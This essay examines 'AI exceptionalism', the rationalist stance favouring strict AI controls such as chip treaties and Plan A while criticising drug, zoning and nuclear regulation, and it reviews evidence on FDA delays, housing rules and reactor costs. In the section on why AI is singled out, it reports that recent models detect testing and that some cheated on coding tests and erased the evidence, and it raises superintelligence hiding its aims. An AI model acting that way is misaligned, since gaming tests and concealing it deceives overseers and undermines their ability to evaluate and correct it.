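# AI exceptionalism: supporting strict rules for AI while opposing regulation elsewhere

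## Who holds this position and what it claims

AI exceptionalism here means favoring strict regulation of advanced artificial intelligence while opposing much of the regulation in other fields. Its supporters argue that most rules in fields such as medicine, housing and energy restrict too much, so that patients wait for useful drugs and cities build too few homes. They still want governments to control advanced AI tightly, in some versions about as tightly as nuclear weapons.

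The best-known people who hold both claims are rationalists, the community of writers and readers that formed around LessWrong, Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten) and similar blogs. Many of them lean libertarian on most questions, so their AI proposals surprise people. Neither claim follows from the other. Someone who thinks government agencies predictably regulate drugs and housing badly has to explain why the same governments would do better with AI, or why it is worth letting them try anyway.

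Scholars also use the phrase in other ways. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) applies it to the habit of treating AI as so novel that its makers deserve liability waivers and deferred accountability. That is nearly the opposite of the meaning here, since it weakens legal control of AI. A law article, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), criticizes "techno-legal exceptionalism", the belief that new technology needs radically new law, arguing that "Fraud is still fraud." A person who wants a treaty on AI chips would count as an exceptionalist in that sense too, though the article also covers digital platforms and biotechnology.

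### The position in its holders' words

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has warned about AI for more than two decades, expresses both parts of this position in his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He counts himself among "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians", after the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, and cites bans on new housing that make rents soar as an example of bad law. But he also asks for a law against any further increase in AI capabilities. He sketches a treaty that would restrict the expensive specialized chips that train and run large AI models to a limited number of data centers, where they could operate only under international supervision.

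Yudkowsky openly calls this "an invocation of force". He says that if a country built an unmonitored data center and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members should destroy the data center with conventional weapons. He defends this as lawful force, which people can avoid because they can learn in advance what it will punish, but he grants that such laws can still be unjust.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long-running surveys of AI news, has campaigned on the first claim. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, his policy group, Balsa Research, wants first to repeal the Jones Act, a 1920 law that reserves shipping between American ports for American ships. It later wants to reform the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires environmental reviews before federal agencies approve projects. A section of his *Medical Roundup #7*, from early 2026, is headed "FDA Delenda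 Est", which adapts the Roman senator Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed and applies it to the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator.

In May 2026, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Mowshowitz supported a permission requirement for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability yet reached. He wanted it limited to the biggest models from the leading laboratories, with formal procedures that officials would find hard to abuse. On those terms, he thought it was good and perhaps already necessary. He also said that the usual arguments against such a regime all still apply: the public gets the benefits later, and well-connected companies get early access. He wrote that supporters had considered the idea only "in extremis with a heavy heart".

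Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, sounds the least comfortable of the three. In *Introducing Plan A* (July 2026), he called preventing technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets", one that even in small doses brings poverty and mass death. In the same essay, he endorses Plan A, a proposal to slow AI down. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, and Alexander did some of the writing. Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of AI chips, inspect each other's data centers and together raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. Alexander acknowledges that everyone who stands in the way of a technology thinks their own case is the justified one, so a rule against doing it without justification "does zero work".

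### Why they single out AI

Their reason is the prospect of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. Yudkowsky's version of the argument starts with how companies make AI models. Engineers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the model performs well. Nobody chooses what the individual numbers do, and nobody understands what most of them do. Capabilities are rising fast, and a model that can improve AI design could help build a better model, which could do the same.

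The next step in the argument is that methods for controlling weaker systems may fail on much smarter ones, as engineering designs often do when scaled up. Engineers usually find such faults by trial and error, but a superintelligence might conceal its aims until humans could no longer stop it, leaving no chance to try again. Yudkowsky points out that recent models can usually detect when someone is testing them, and that some have cheated on coding tests and removed the evidence. He fears an existential risk, a term that covers human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

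The economic concept of an externality helps fit this position into a free-market outlook. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as factory smoke that drifts over the neighbors. *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* argues that wanting polluters to pay for a big externality is consistent with libertarianism, and treats the danger from AI similarly. Yudkowsky likewise sorts products by whom they endanger, and puts superintelligence among those that kill people on the other side of the planet.

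Plenty of informed people reject the premise. Mowshowitz collected many of their objections in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). One of these critics, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, found the plan so implausible that he did not know where to start. Lee does not believe that superintelligence implies near-omnipotence, and he thinks each side finds the other's intuition baffling. Mowshowitz disagrees with him but accepts that people who do not expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and anything like it.

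The case for milder AI rules depends less on the claim that superintelligence is both close and deadly. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank, argued before the 2024 election that one can doubt whether superintelligence is near and still want the leading laboratories to disclose what they are building. In his view, uncertainty alone makes it worth keeping the option to act. Disclosure would be a small burden if the danger proved imaginary, but a worldwide halt would be a large one and is therefore much harder to justify without that claim.

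### What "strict" can mean

People who argue about regulation often have different instruments in mind. Liability is the least intrusive in advance, since a firm does as it likes and pays afterward for the harm it causes. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) counts ordinary tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, among the mechanisms that already govern AI. The apocalypse-insurance essay goes further and proposes liability insurance, on the grounds that limited liability, which caps what a company's owners can lose, subsidizes risk.

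Standards are requirements that a firm must meet, but they don't require it to get permission first. Disclosure duties are among the mildest standards proposed for AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, mainly require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Hammond's proposal adds safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. California's legislature had earlier passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Alexander, who told its supporters' story in *SB 1047 Our Side Of The Story*, describes it as forcing AI companies to take some steps against catastrophe.

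Under prior approval, nobody may make or sell a product until a regulator permits it. The United States requires it for new drugs and many buildings. Critics of ordinary regulation dislike this kind of regulation most. Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?*, which starts with the boards that vet the ethics of medical trials, calls for going beyond "the review-and-approval paradigm". Mowshowitz's permission requirement for frontier models fits that paradigm, so his position is harder to defend than a call for disclosure alone.

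In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, also from July 2026, Alexander argues that prohibition, which forbids an activity outright, does harm in two ways. People lose the thing itself, and enforcement does further damage, as the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and drug cartels. After 2030, Plan A would ban companies from training new open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Alexander considers this a real loss of freedom.

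Most of Plan A is arms control, meaning an agreement among states to limit a dangerous technology and let each other verify compliance. Chip factories, their customers and the data centers that house the chips would all register with the government and submit to inspection. The chips would eventually carry software that lets either the American or the Chinese government stop them from running. Any data center that trains AI would have to publish basic facts about its operations and be able to prove that it runs the code it claims to. Alexander likens the scheme to American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax, which burden doctors and patients a good deal without turning the country into a police state. He guesses that chipmaking would go from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th. He writes that "the neoliberal in me" regrets any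 rise in the price of a good, but he expects this one to be a few percent.

The Plan A group calls a stricter option Plan S, for "Shut It All Down". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organization, prefers it. He expects that people who work with AI systems on controlling AI will converge on wrong answers and push ahead anyway. The Plan A group sympathizes but thinks a full shutdown would win too little support and would not last.

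### The four combinations

Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz and Alexander support strict rules for AI and light rules elsewhere. Hammond holds a weaker version of this position. He says one can be an "accelerationist" about housing, transportation and health care and still worry about AI, but he considers most proposed AI regulations premature or ill-conceived.

The standard libertarian view favors light rules for both AI and other industries. Reason magazine ran an article headlined "We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI". According to *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, the economist would rely on competition and the rule of law instead of preemptive rules. Some rationalists also hold this view. Maxwell Tabarrok argued for it in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* on the rationalist forum LessWrong, where his other posts include "Surgery Works Well Without The FDA".

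The European Union comes closest to having strict rules for both AI and other industries. It has long applied a precautionary approach to chemicals and genetically modified crops, and its AI Act of 2024 covers AI across much of the economy. Hammond cites that Act as a warning. He argues that rules based on uses and risks often reach much further than rules aimed at a few laboratories, even though they sound friendlier to markets.

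Few people defend light rules for AI and strict rules elsewhere as a principle, but the Trump administration came close to practicing this combination until the spring of 2026. It spoke against AI regulation, while in February its FDA refused to review Moderna's application for an mRNA flu vaccine. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who had hoped for a less paternalistic agency, described the result in *I Regret to Inform You that the FDA is FDAing Again* (2026) as "paternalism with different preferences". The agency later backed down somewhat. The example is imperfect because in January the administration had already made AI chipmakers vet their customers. By May it was stopping the AI company Anthropic from giving more firms access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. It also banned another Anthropic model, Claude Fable, until the company promised extra safeguards.

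Some people fall between these categories. Dean Ball, a policy writer and classical liberal, opposes nearly all AI regulation, along with pauses and bans. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he says he is no "doomer" and is skeptical of existential risk. He still wants the state to manage catastrophic risks from AI. Ball opposed SB 1047 but supports SB 53, as he explained in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He worries that premature rules are hard to undo and can cause the outcome they were meant to prevent. He also expects rules based on the computing power used to train a model to become outdated, and would regulate the companies instead. Hammond, whose politics are similar, favors the computing threshold as a temporary measure because it is simple.

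### Disagreement among rationalists

Many rationalists do not share the position, and some object on grounds of safety more than liberty. The LessWrong post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* warns that early rules could fit the technology badly and that nobody could later remove them. It cites as a precedent NEPA, which in practice has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but none for many similar renewable projects. It adds that a frightened legislature might write rules so heavy that they mainly disempower the country that adopts them.

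In a reply to Maxwell Tabarrok's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said Tabarrok had failed to engage with the arguments for regulation aimed specifically at existential risk. People who share Tabarrok's doubts about government do not always favor light rules. One commenter on the summary of Cochrane's views agreed that government regulation of AI would probably work out badly, and so preferred an international pause, which requires less technical competence from officials.

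## Why critics say drug agencies and zoning boards block too much

A regulator that requires prior approval can err by approving something harmful or by blocking something that would have done good. Critics of drug agencies and zoning boards say that officials suffer much more for a bad approval than for a wrongful refusal, so even able and well-meaning officials refuse and delay too often. Critics say the same of nuclear regulators.

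### Who gets the blame

If an FDA reviewer approves a drug that turns out to damage the liver, doctors can identify the injured patients, reporters can interview the families, and Congress can ask who signed the approval. If the reviewer holds back a drug that would have prevented heart attacks, people go on dying of heart attacks as before, and no family can tell whether the drug would have saved their relative. Alex Tabarrok, in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), says the victims of such refusals lie in an "invisible graveyard", a phrase rationalists have taken up.

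FDA officials have described the pressure to avoid mistaken approvals. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 article by the political scientist David Seidman, quotes the agency's commissioner at the time, who could not find a single congressional hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug. Hearings attacking approvals had been so frequent over ten years that the agency had not tried to count them. Henry Miller, a former FDA official quoted in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, says that one mistaken approval of a prominent product can ruin a career, so reviewers avoid that error "at any cost".

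Drug agencies also face pressure to approve drugs. Drug companies lobby for approvals, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader told the Senate that their influence was a thousand times greater than that of consumer groups. Patients with fatal diseases also campaign for faster access. The blame argument gives a reason to expect too much caution, but critics need evidence about drugs and buildings to show how much there is and whether the lobbying cancels it out.

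### What the 1962 drug law did

A 1938 law required American drug companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. They could start selling it after sixty days unless the agency objected. The sedative thalidomide later caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the American market because she thought the company had tested it too little. In 1962 Congress amended the law to require companies to prove with controlled trials that a drug worked, and to give the FDA control over how they tested drugs on people. Applications became much longer. Seidman reports that one company needed 430 pages for a drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for another in 1968.

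In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious estimate of the costs and benefits of the 1962 change in drug law. His model predicted the number of new drugs each year, mainly from the size of the prescription market two years earlier, and it fitted the years before 1962 well. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, reports that the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after the change, while the actual figure was 16.

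A drop like that could be good news if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors, demand for a new drug would fall once doctors had a few years' experience with it. He found little sign of this before 1962, so he concluded there had been little waste for the law to prevent. He estimated that the law saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million in drugs and information and another $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

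The FDA answered Peltzman at Senate hearings in 1973. It said that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, which Peltzman knew and had tried to allow for in his model, and that the number of really important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman replied that "important" was a subjective category, and that an unpublished version of the agency's own list did show a significant change. Senator Gaylord Nelson kept demanding that he name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman, who was no pharmacologist, wouldn't do it. His estimate depended as much on drugs that nobody had ever developed, which he could not have named.

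Nelson's better objection was that doctors' buying habits are a poor guide to whether drugs work. He cited a drug that doctors prescribed often, although most experts thought they should hardly use it. Seidman similarly argues that a doctor who isn't running large controlled experiments learns little from experience and relies heavily on what the manufacturer says. If so, steady demand for a drug is weak evidence of its value. Peltzman's evidence that the law cut the number of new drugs therefore looks stronger than his evidence that the lost drugs were good. The number of new drugs in the United States also fell 54 percent relative to Britain, which makes a worldwide shortage of ideas a less likely explanation.

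Thalidomide, the usual defense of the 1962 law, supports only part of it. Kelsey blocked the drug under the older safety rules, and Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* that the new law would not have prevented the tragedy. Thalidomide better supports the law's controls on human testing. Before 1962 the manufacturer had handed out more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets through some 1,200 American doctors, who had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Ten deformed babies were born to American women who took those tablets early in pregnancy.

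### The drug lag

Comparing countries is another way to test the critics' claim. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, tabulated the drugs that reached Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. Britain had many that America lacked, and Wardell judged most of them worth having. British doctors considered them important, but most American doctors hadn't heard of them. People came to call this gap the drug lag. One FDA official with power over heart drugs was responsible for part of it. FDA staff told Seidman that this official distrusted the companies and thought there were already enough drugs on the market. The agency approved no new heart drugs from 1968 to 1972.

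*Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, written by critics who want FDA approval to be voluntary, cites work showing that the FDA lagged behind its counterparts in Britain, France, Spain and Germany from about 1970 to 1993. It also cites a 1985 study by Dale Gieringer, who estimated that the FDA's extra caution prevented 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in a bad case, while its delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade. Even the lowest estimate of deaths from delay is about twice the highest estimate of casualties prevented, though Gieringer warned that his data were uncertain.

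One of the critics' favorite examples shows how hard it is to weigh the harm delay causes against the harm it prevents. Wardell estimated in 1978 that practolol, a beta-blocker heart drug, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But Britain had already restricted practolol because it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen. By waiting, American regulators had avoided that harm. But the FDA was also slow to approve safer beta-blockers. It did not allow one for preventing second heart attacks until 1981, despite clinical evidence from as early as 1974.

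The critics report that the United States and Spain each withdrew about 3 percent of their approved drugs for safety reasons, and Britain about 4 percent. If American caution had made approved drugs much safer, one might expect the American share to be clearly lower than the other two. But Britain and Spain approved more drugs, so similar percentages mean that a larger number of dangerous drugs reached their patients.

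Most of these numbers describe the FDA of decades ago. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. Mulligan cites research finding that this brought patients large gains with minimal loss of safety, which suggests that earlier reviews were slower than necessary. The United States now usually gets new drugs before Europe. Critics today complain less about review times than about the cost of the trials that come before review.

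Generic drugs make a cleaner test because doctors have years of experience with a drug by the time a company copies it. The law required the FDA to decide on generics within 180 days, but in 2015 the median wait was 42 months. Mulligan finds that monthly approvals rose from 54 to 73 after a new commissioner and a new law gave priority to competition in 2017. Retail drug prices, adjusted for inflation, fell 1.5 percent over the next two years, after rising 3.7 percent over the previous two. He grants that changes in Medicaid enrollment may explain some of the price change, but it is hard to see how the long wait had protected patients.

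### How much proof a drug should need

The most careful study of whether the FDA asks for too much evidence is *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019). By convention, a drug trial may have at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing a drug that does nothing, whether the disease is mild or fatal. In an earlier version with the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) note that medicine took such conventions from other industries, particularly manufacturing. Scrapping a good machine part does much less harm than rejecting a good cancer drug.

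The method adds up the harm that a trial can be expected to do and picks the design that makes the total smallest. Suppose N people have the disease and the trial puts n patients in each of two groups. Let a be the harm per person from taking a useless drug with side effects, and b the harm per person from going without a drug that works. If the drug has an even chance of working, then:

expected harm = ½ × [N·a × P(approve a useless drug) + n·a] + ½ × [N·b × P(reject a good drug) + n·γ·N·b]

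The n·a term covers trial patients who take a useless drug. The last term covers the harm from delay, since a bigger trial takes longer and everyone with the disease has to wait. The 2015 version sets γ at 0.00004, so the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each group counts as 4 percent of the harm of rejecting a good drug. It takes a and b from a study that rated the death and disability caused by various conditions on a scale from 0 to 1. Side effects get 0.07, pancreatic cancer 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. By these values, missing a good drug for pancreatic cancer is about ten times as bad per patient as approving a useless one, while missing a good drug for prostate cancer is somewhat less bad than approving a useless one.

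These are some of the results from the 2015 version:

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.05% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.32% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% | 2,414 |

The published 2019 figures are close to these, at 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. So the answer to the title's question depends on the disease.

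Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Adumbrations Of Aducanumab*, overstates this work when he cites it as finding that the FDA might be slightly too aggressive in "a tiny few disease categories" and is much too conservative overall. In the 2015 version, the best limit is looser than 2.5 percent for 20 of the 25 diseases and stricter for the other five. But those five, which include diabetes and chronic lung disease, account for about three-quarters of all the cases in the table.

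The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a drug has even odds of working. If only one in five of the drugs that reach a final trial works, the same formula lowers the pancreatic limit from about 28 percent to about 7 percent. At one in ten, it is about 4 percent. Those limits are still looser than the standard one, but by much less. The model also assumes the same side effects for every drug and leaves out price. I trust its general conclusion, that fatal diseases deserve looser limits than mild ones, more than any particular number.

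### A pill and a nutrient fluid

Zvi Mowshowitz's best-known case is Paxlovid, Pfizer's pill for Covid-19. In November 2021 the trial stopped early because the drug was working so well that it seemed unethical to keep giving half the patients a placebo. According to Mowshowitz's summary, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Paxlovid Paradox* (2021), doctors could not legally prescribe the drug because nobody had yet proved to the FDA that it was safe and effective, even though the results were too good for researchers to continue testing it. The FDA authorized it on December 22, about seven weeks after Pfizer announced the results.

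It is unclear how many people died because of those weeks of delay. Mowshowitz's estimates ran from about 5,000 Americans, counting only the pills that Pfizer would have had ready, to about 30,000. One reader, Ian Fellows, objected in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The FDA And Paxlovid* that if Pfizer could not make enough pills, the delay caused almost no deaths, since patients would use every pill sooner or later. Mowshowitz answers that companies build factories earlier when they expect quick approval. That is plausible, but most of his larger figure then depends on a guess about what Pfizer would have done.

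Alexander's example is Omegaven, a fish-oil fluid for babies who have to be fed through a vein. The standard American fluid used soybean oil, and many babies on it developed liver disease. Alexander first described FDA officials as letting babies die for twenty years. The blogger Kevin Drum disputed this at Jabberwocking, and Alexander corrected much of it in Astral Codex Ten's *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*. The FDA approved the first emergency import in 48 hours and later paid for a small trial, which found that Omegaven cut deaths by a factor of four. This was too little evidence to persuade other hospitals, but enough that the doctors in Boston would no longer put babies in a control group.

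Omegaven saved its first baby in 2004 and received full approval fourteen years later. For eight of those years, the FDA had no application to consider, because the manufacturer saw no profit in paying for approval of a cheap product for a rare disease. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Drum On The Fish Oil Story*, Alexander cut his estimate of preventable harm from twenty years to about ten. He still blames the system, because "everything starts out illegal" and somebody has to pay to change that. I find the corrected story more convincing than the original because it depends only on an approval process too expensive for a product that few people will buy, not on a callous official.

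### What weak approvals cost

The FDA also approves drugs it should reject. Its accelerated approval program, created in 1992, allows drugs for serious diseases onto the market based on indirect evidence, such as a laboratory measurement that may predict whether patients get better. In 2021 the FDA used this program to approve aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that cost about $50,000 a year. Aducanumab clears a protein called amyloid from the brain, but the best studies did not find that it helped patients think or remember. Alexander acknowledged that it was probably a bad drug, and a reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Aducanumab* thought even this was too generous. The manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024.

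Alexander still defends accelerated approval because it also brought in AIDS drugs that worked. He guesses that getting them a few years sooner prevented about 100,000 deaths. By that estimate, the program would do more good than harm even if it approved many drugs like aducanumab. FDA approval now determines both whether doctors may prescribe a drug and whether insurers must pay for it. He suggests separating the two decisions so that a patient could try a doubtful drug without everyone else having to pay for it.

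A more basic defense of strict approval is that companies run large, honest trials because the FDA makes them. Before 1962, Seidman writes, much of the evidence the agency saw amounted to testimonials. In Latin American countries with looser rules, companies made broader claims for their drugs and disclosed less about the dangers. A good trial helps every doctor and insurer who reads it, but a company that could sell its drug without one would have less reason to pay for it.

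The critics answer that doctors already do without the FDA's judgment much of the time, because once the agency has approved a drug for one use, they may prescribe it for others. Most hospital patients receive at least one drug this way. Amoxicillin, for example, became a standard treatment for stomach ulcers without FDA trials for that use. This is a good argument for letting doctors act on evidence from other sources, but a weaker one for abolishing proof of efficacy, since these drugs have already gone through trials for another use.

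The FDA has recently made changes that partly address the critics' complaints. In June 2025 it announced vouchers that promise a decision within one or two months, instead of the usual ten to twelve, for drugs it considers national priorities. In January 2026 it issued nonbinding draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence and so may need fewer patients. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a statistician's review, notes that the guidance first proposes calibrating the trial to the usual kind of limit on false approvals. A company that does this may run a smaller trial, but the FDA would still hold a pancreatic cancer drug and a prostate cancer drug to the same limit.

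### Zoning and the many vetoes

A new apartment building in an American city may need approval from planning staff, a design board, a planning commission and the city council. In some states it also needs an environmental review, which opponents can challenge in court. If there are six such steps and nine in ten projects pass each one, only about 53 percent pass all six, even though no single body looks obstructive. Developers pay interest on the land while they wait, and some never apply.

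Blame also falls unevenly in zoning. Neighbors know that a new building will take away their sunlight or parking, so they come to the hearing. The people who would live there don't know it yet, and many of them live in other cities and can't vote in this one. Council members hear complaints for years about a building they approve, but they rarely meet anyone who had to live somewhere else because they blocked one.

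For several years, critics of zoning could cite a very large estimate of the damage it does. In *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, Hsieh and Moretti (2019) studied 220 metropolitan areas. They argued that the most productive cities, such as New York and San Francisco, had restricted housing so much that many workers had to take less productive jobs elsewhere. They estimated that this had lowered American economic growth by 36 percent between 1964 and 2009, and that loosening those restrictions in just three cities would have raised national output by 3.7 percent.

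The number has not held up. In 2021 the economist Bryan Caplan found errors in the paper's calculations, and Hsieh and Moretti accepted his corrections, as he relates in Bet On It's *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation*. Greaney (2026), in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, a comment in the journal that had published the original, reran the model and found that loosening the rules would lower output. He traced the discrepancy to errors in the code. He also found that the results depended on whether people were counted singly or in thousands. After he fixed this unit problem, loosening the rules did raise output, but only by roughly 0.04 percent, about a hundredth of the original figure. In today's economy, that is about $11 billion a year instead of $1.1 trillion.

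Hsieh disputed an earlier draft of the critique in a referee report, which Caplan published in Bet On It's *Hsieh Replies to Greaney*. He said the draft ignored economy-wide effects that make the choice of unit harmless. Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* (2023) observed that this doesn't answer the charge about the code. For now, Greaney's estimate is a better one to use than the 36 percent.

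The case against zoning doesn't depend on that number, though. If scarcity adds $500 to a monthly rent, the tenant loses $6,000 a year to the landlord. Even if national output hardly changes, the tenant is still poorer, and somebody else has moved two hours from work. But critics can no longer claim that zoning reform would make the whole country dramatically richer.

Neighbors also have reasons to object. A large building can bring construction noise, crowded schools and more traffic, whether or not the people next door agreed to it. Many of the vetoes date from a time when officials bulldozed whole neighborhoods for highways and residents had no way to stop them. But the problems a new building causes are local and mostly modest, and a city could deal with many of them through fees or published building rules, without letting opponents reopen the argument over each project.

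Several states have recently made new housing harder to block. In June 2025 California exempted most new housing within its cities from state environmental review. Another California law, in force since July 2026, allows apartment buildings near major transit stops even where local zoning forbids them. Texas now requires its larger cities to allow apartments on much of their commercial land. Builders still have to meet fire and safety codes, but fewer people can block their projects. It will take some years to see how much housing these laws produce.

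### Where the evidence points

Critics of drug agencies have shown that officials had strong reasons to be too cautious, and that for about two decades American patients waited longer than Europeans for new drugs without getting much extra safety. They have also shown that the present standard of proof is probably too strict for the deadliest diseases, though not for every disease. On housing, critics explain well why cities build too little, but their estimate of the cost to the economy is weak. I think this evidence shows that regulators tend to restrict too much in fields where many people would benefit from an approval and the harm from a mistaken one has a limit.

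The formula for drug trials yields looser rules for pancreatic cancer because it assigns the harm from a useless drug a small, fixed value of 0.07 per patient. If that value were high enough, the same formula would yield stricter rules than the FDA's.

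## Nuclear power: how safety rules raised costs, and what that warns about AI

Nuclear power is a harder case for critics of regulation than drugs or housing, because a bad reactor accident can force a region to evacuate, but they still think regulators went too far. In their account, officials kept adding rules against rare accidents and tiny doses of radiation until reactors cost too much to build, and utilities burned coal and gas instead, which killed far more people. Opponents of AI regulation often cite this history as a warning.

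### How a radiation standard can keep tightening

American radiation rules are based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is too small to do harm. The model predicts as many extra cancers among a thousand people who each receive one unit of radiation as among a hundred people who each receive ten. Researchers cannot check this directly at very low doses, because the predicted cancers are too few to detect among cancers from other causes.

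If every dose of radiation does some harm, a plant that is already below the legal limit could reduce harm further by lowering exposure. So for about fifty years the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also told companies to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to adding a second rule to a road that already has a speed limit of 55 miles per hour.

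Critics worry about the word "reasonably" because what a company can reasonably do depends partly on what it can afford. In an example with invented numbers, a reactor produces 8 million megawatt-hours a year, each $4 cheaper than power from coal. Its radiation causes two deaths a year, far more than a real plant's would. Each halving of the dose costs $1 per megawatt-hour, or $8 million a year.

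The first halving prevents one death a year for $8 million, which is close to the value economists often put on a life. The second prevents half a death for the same money, or $16 million per death prevented. The third costs $32 million per death and the fourth $64 million, which uses up the reactor's price advantage. If coal power then becomes $2 more expensive, the company can afford two more halvings, at $128 million and $256 million per death. The reactor never gets cheaper than coal, because the company has to spend any savings on another cut in the dose.

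The actual regulation is less crude, because it tells officials to weigh the cost of an improvement against its benefit to public health. An official who did that strictly would have stopped after the first halving or two. The standard tightens indefinitely only if officials base it on what the company can afford.

### New rules for half-built reactors

ALARA mostly concerns radiation from plants that are already running. Most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant, and the bigger problem there was that the rules kept changing. According to the Institute for Progress's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), the number of official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Officials often applied new requirements to plants already under construction.

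If a new rule requires a pipe to pass through a beam, an engineer can easily allow for this on a drawing. Once the beam is in place, workers have to cut and reinforce it, or engineers have to redesign the piping while other crews wait. In a 1980 survey, workers at nuclear sites reported losing 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, 8 hours to crowding and waiting for other crews, and nearly 6 hours to redoing work. At Diablo Canyon in California, thousands of small changes to stop parts from colliding each needed a drawing and an engineer's approval, which took days or weeks.

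New rules increased most sharply after two events. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that reactors needed full environmental reviews. Licensing stopped for two years. Ted Nordhaus writes in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* that reactors finished under the new rules took more than two years longer and cost about 25 percent more.

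The second was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when a reactor lost its cooling and part of its core melted. The roughly two million people living within 50 miles received, on average, about a sixth of the radiation of a chest X-ray, and long-term studies found no detectable effect on their health. The NRC nevertheless froze licensing and then issued hundreds of new requirements. Companies were still building about a third of the American fleet at the time, as Nordhaus notes in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*.

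Some of the new rules were overdue. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a company proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault, and experts had thought a meltdown extremely unlikely until one happened at Three Mile Island. The critics have a stronger case against imposing the rules on half-built plants than against the rules themselves.

### How much of the cost came from regulation

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) is the widest comparison of building costs, covering 349 reactors in seven countries. American reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. The cost figures exclude interest, so longer borrowing does not explain the increase. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus infer that licensing, delays and refits contributed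 significantly, but they do not estimate how much of the increase regulation caused.

They also found that costs rose much less in most other countries. In South Korea, costs fell by about half between 1972 and 1997, though the figures come from the utility and nobody has audited them independently. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) argue in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that the study cherry-picked data and should not have left out interest.

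Delay adds to a project's interest costs, especially when rates are high. If a company spends evenly over six years and borrows at 4 percent, interest adds about 13 percent to the bill. Over twelve years, it adds about 28 percent. If the company borrows at 12 percent, those figures rise to about 43 and 113 percent. American utilities faced both long delays and high interest rates around 1980, and regulators were responsible for part of the delay but not for the rates.

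*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the rise in the cost of a standard American plant between 1976 and 1987. A government report from the time blamed new safety rules, companies' reactions to them, constant redesign and low morale, but did not estimate how much each contributed. The 72 percent therefore does not measure the cost of regulation, although much of the indirect work involved meeting requirements.

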